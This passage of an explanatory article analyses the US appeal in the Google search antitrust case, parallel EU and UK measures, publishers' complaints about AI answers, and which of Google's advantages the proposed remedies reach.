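The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Mehta considered these questions in the wrong order. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court case about the chemicals company du Pont, which had illegally acquired shares in another company. A lower court had not required du Pont to sell the shares because a sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, holding that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider hardship only when choosing between remedies that would work. Mehta never decided whether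 his remedies would work without a payment ban.

The department's other strong point concerns Apple. Mehta found in 2024 that Google's payments, $20 billion in 2022, discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine. Apple already has a web index, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). One-year contracts do little to reduce the disincentive, because Apple would still give up billions of dollars by competing with Google.

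A ban would therefore probably have the most effect on Apple, which has the money and some of the technology to build an alternative. A small browser company with no good alternative to Google might just lose income.

### Did search profits buy Google's position in AI?

More than 20 groups and companies have filed amicus briefs, which outsiders submit to advise a court. Many have money at stake. Apple, Samsung and Mozilla receive payments from Google, while OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo could get Google's data.

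Ramzanali and Thayer, the American Economic Liberties Project, and a group of economists and technology scholars that includes Fiona Scott Morton each filed one of the briefs. They argue that Google used search profits to build its position in AI. For more than a decade, illegal contracts increased the profits that Google could spend on researchers, chips and data centres. Google made many of these investments before investors were willing to give AI start-ups billions of dollars. It would keep the benefits of that spending even if the contracts ended.

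But only part of Google's search profit came from breaking the law. The division that includes Search made $39.2 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. If the contracts produced a tenth of that, the $3.9 billion would be equal to about 8% of what Alphabet spent on data centres and equipment that quarter. If they produced half, it would be 38%. Nobody has established the actual share, and Mehta ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to.

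Google says it won because its product was better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Mehta's praise for Google's search engine supports part of this. But the Justice Department asks why Google would pay $26 billion a year for defaults that rivals had no chance of winning. In the auction described above, Google pays $30 million only because it would otherwise lose the default.

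Google objects that sharing data would reward rivals for work they had not done. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, said that the company would invest less in search if it could not keep the returns. For example, Google might spend $50 million on an improvement that would earn it $80 million, but not if copying by rivals would cut those earnings to $40 million. Rivals might also invest less, and keep buying Google's results instead of building their own index. The effect on investment is probably the best argument against stronger remedies, which are opposed by Geoffrey Manne, a law and economics scholar who signed another of the amicus briefs.

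Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, answered Murphy that better rivals would give Google more reason to improve. Mehta took Murphy's objection seriously. He limited the index data to one snapshot, left out Google's ranking methods and made the right to buy results shrink over time. These limits make the objection fairly weak against the remedies Mehta ordered. It would be much stronger against the broader sharing that the plaintiffs requested, which could have continued for ten years.

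### The appeal

Google filed its opening brief in May 2026, asking the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the whole decision. The government responded in July by asking the court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but reverse the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October the states also asked for a ban on default payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes their warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

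Google argues that its browser agreements, including the one with Apple, were not exclusive because its partners could still deal with rivals. The government answers that a default can exclude competitors in practice even if the contract lets partners deal with them. It also says its case does not depend on the browser agreements. The Android contracts alone covered 19.4% of American searches. If the browser agreements and downloaded copies of Chrome accounted for about half of all searches, the Android contracts covered about 39% of the rest.

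The two sides also disagree about whether the court can extend the data remedies to AI chatbots. Google says it cannot, because chatbots were not part of the markets in which Google broke the law. The government points out that Google itself proposed extending the contract rules to AI products. It also cites the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which the same appeals court approved remedies covering a newer kind of software that had played no part in the original violation. That precedent makes Google's position difficult, though Google argues that the software in the Microsoft case could have helped competitors in the monopolised market, while chatbots do not help rival search engines.

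If the appeals court reverses the finding that Google broke the law, the remedies will be thrown out too. If it upholds only part of that finding, Mehta may have to reconsider the remedies. A win for the government on payments would change Google's business the most. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge on facts and on the choice of remedy, so each side's best chance is to show that Mehta misunderstood the law.

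The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear oral argument in the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. Even if the judges hear the case in December, a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

The parties are fighting over how to carry out the remedies. In October Google told Mehta's court that enforcers were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some conflict was predictable because the judgment left important details for later, including the privacy safeguards, the number of data releases and how quickly rivals must stop using Google's results. Delays over these details help Google because the judgment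 expires after six years, whether or not rivals have had time to use the data.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms in advance, so regulators do not have to prove that an illegal contract caused each problem they want to fix. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings, each with a six-month timetable, to specify what the law requires of Google.

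The European Commission wants developers of rival assistants to have the same access to Android's features as Gemini. An assistant that can't respond to a spoken command or work inside other apps is at a disadvantage even if it comes installed on the phone. The American judgment allows a phone maker to choose another assistant, and the European measure would help that assistant work as well as Google's.

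The other concerns search data. European law already requires Google to share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines on fair terms. The Commission is looking at how Google should do this and whether chatbot developers can have the data too. Mehta had to answer the same question about chatbot developers when he decided who could be a qualified competitor.

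Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allows the authority to set rules specifically for Google. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed rules on fair ranking, choice screens and publishers' control over their content. Choice screens are unlikely to change much, as the Bing experiment suggested. The American plaintiffs themselves told Judge Mehta that five years of choice screens in Europe had produced no significant shift.

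### Publishers' complaints

Publishers want to appear in Google's ordinary results without supplying material for its AI answers. Google offers them a setting called Google-Extended, but the plaintiffs told Mehta that it did not stop Google from using their pages to train the AI in Search. To prevent that, a publisher would have had to give up all its traffic from Google. Mehta rejected the plaintiffs' proposal for a fuller opt-out because it had nothing to do with the default contracts.

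Some publishers have therefore sued Google themselves. Chegg, an online education company, did so in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, followed in September. Both argue that Google uses its power in search to make websites supply content for answers that take away their readers. Google called Penske's claims meritless. Mehta's finding that Google has a monopoly in search should help the publishers, but they still have to prove that Google used that monopoly to harm them.

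In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content in AI Overviews. British proposals would let publishers opt out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search results.

An opt-out would help some publishers more than others. If one of twenty sites with the same recipe withdraws, Google can write its summary from the other nineteen. The site loses its link in the summary, which still appears above the site's search result and takes clicks from it. A newspaper with an exclusive story has a better chance of being paid, because Google can't easily get the information elsewhere. Publishers would gain much more if they could withdraw together or if Google had to pay all of them.

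### Which advantages the remedies reach

The measures in the United States, Europe and Britain deal mainly with placement and search data.

| Measure | Stage | Advantage it affects | What Google keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on exclusive and tied contracts | Ordered in the US | Placement on other companies' phones and browsers | Placement in Chrome, Search and Workspace |
| Ban on default payments | Rejected in the US, under appeal | The same placement, more strongly | Partners and users who prefer Google anyway |
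| Sale of Chrome | Rejected in the US, not appealed | Placement in the browser | Android and Search |
| Sharing index and user data | Ordered in the US | Search data | Ranking methods and Gemini's training data |
| Selling search results and ads | Ordered in the US | Search data and advertising income | Its full index, and most results after the limit falls |
| Opening Android to rival assistants | EU proceedings opened in January 2026 | Placement | The Gemini app and its existing users |
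| Sharing search data | EU proceedings opened in January 2026 | Search data | Ranking methods |
| Letting publishers opt out of AI answers | Proposed in the UK in January 2026 | The supply of pages for AI answers | Pages from publishers that stay in |

None of them directly affects Google's cloud sales or its chips. Google can still offer Gemini to companies that store their data with it, give its own products first use of its TPUs, and rent the rest to Anthropic. Mehta also rejected a proposal to make Google report its investments to the plaintiffs, because he found it had no connection with the illegal contracts. Regulators would therefore have to bring a new case to pursue questions about Google's stake in Anthropic.

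A ban on default payments could help Google's chip and cloud businesses for a while. If Google stopped paying $26 billion a year and most partners kept it as the default, a year's savings would cover about half of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The ban would reduce what Google can spend on AI only if Google lost more advertising revenue from partners and users moving to a rival than it saved in payments.
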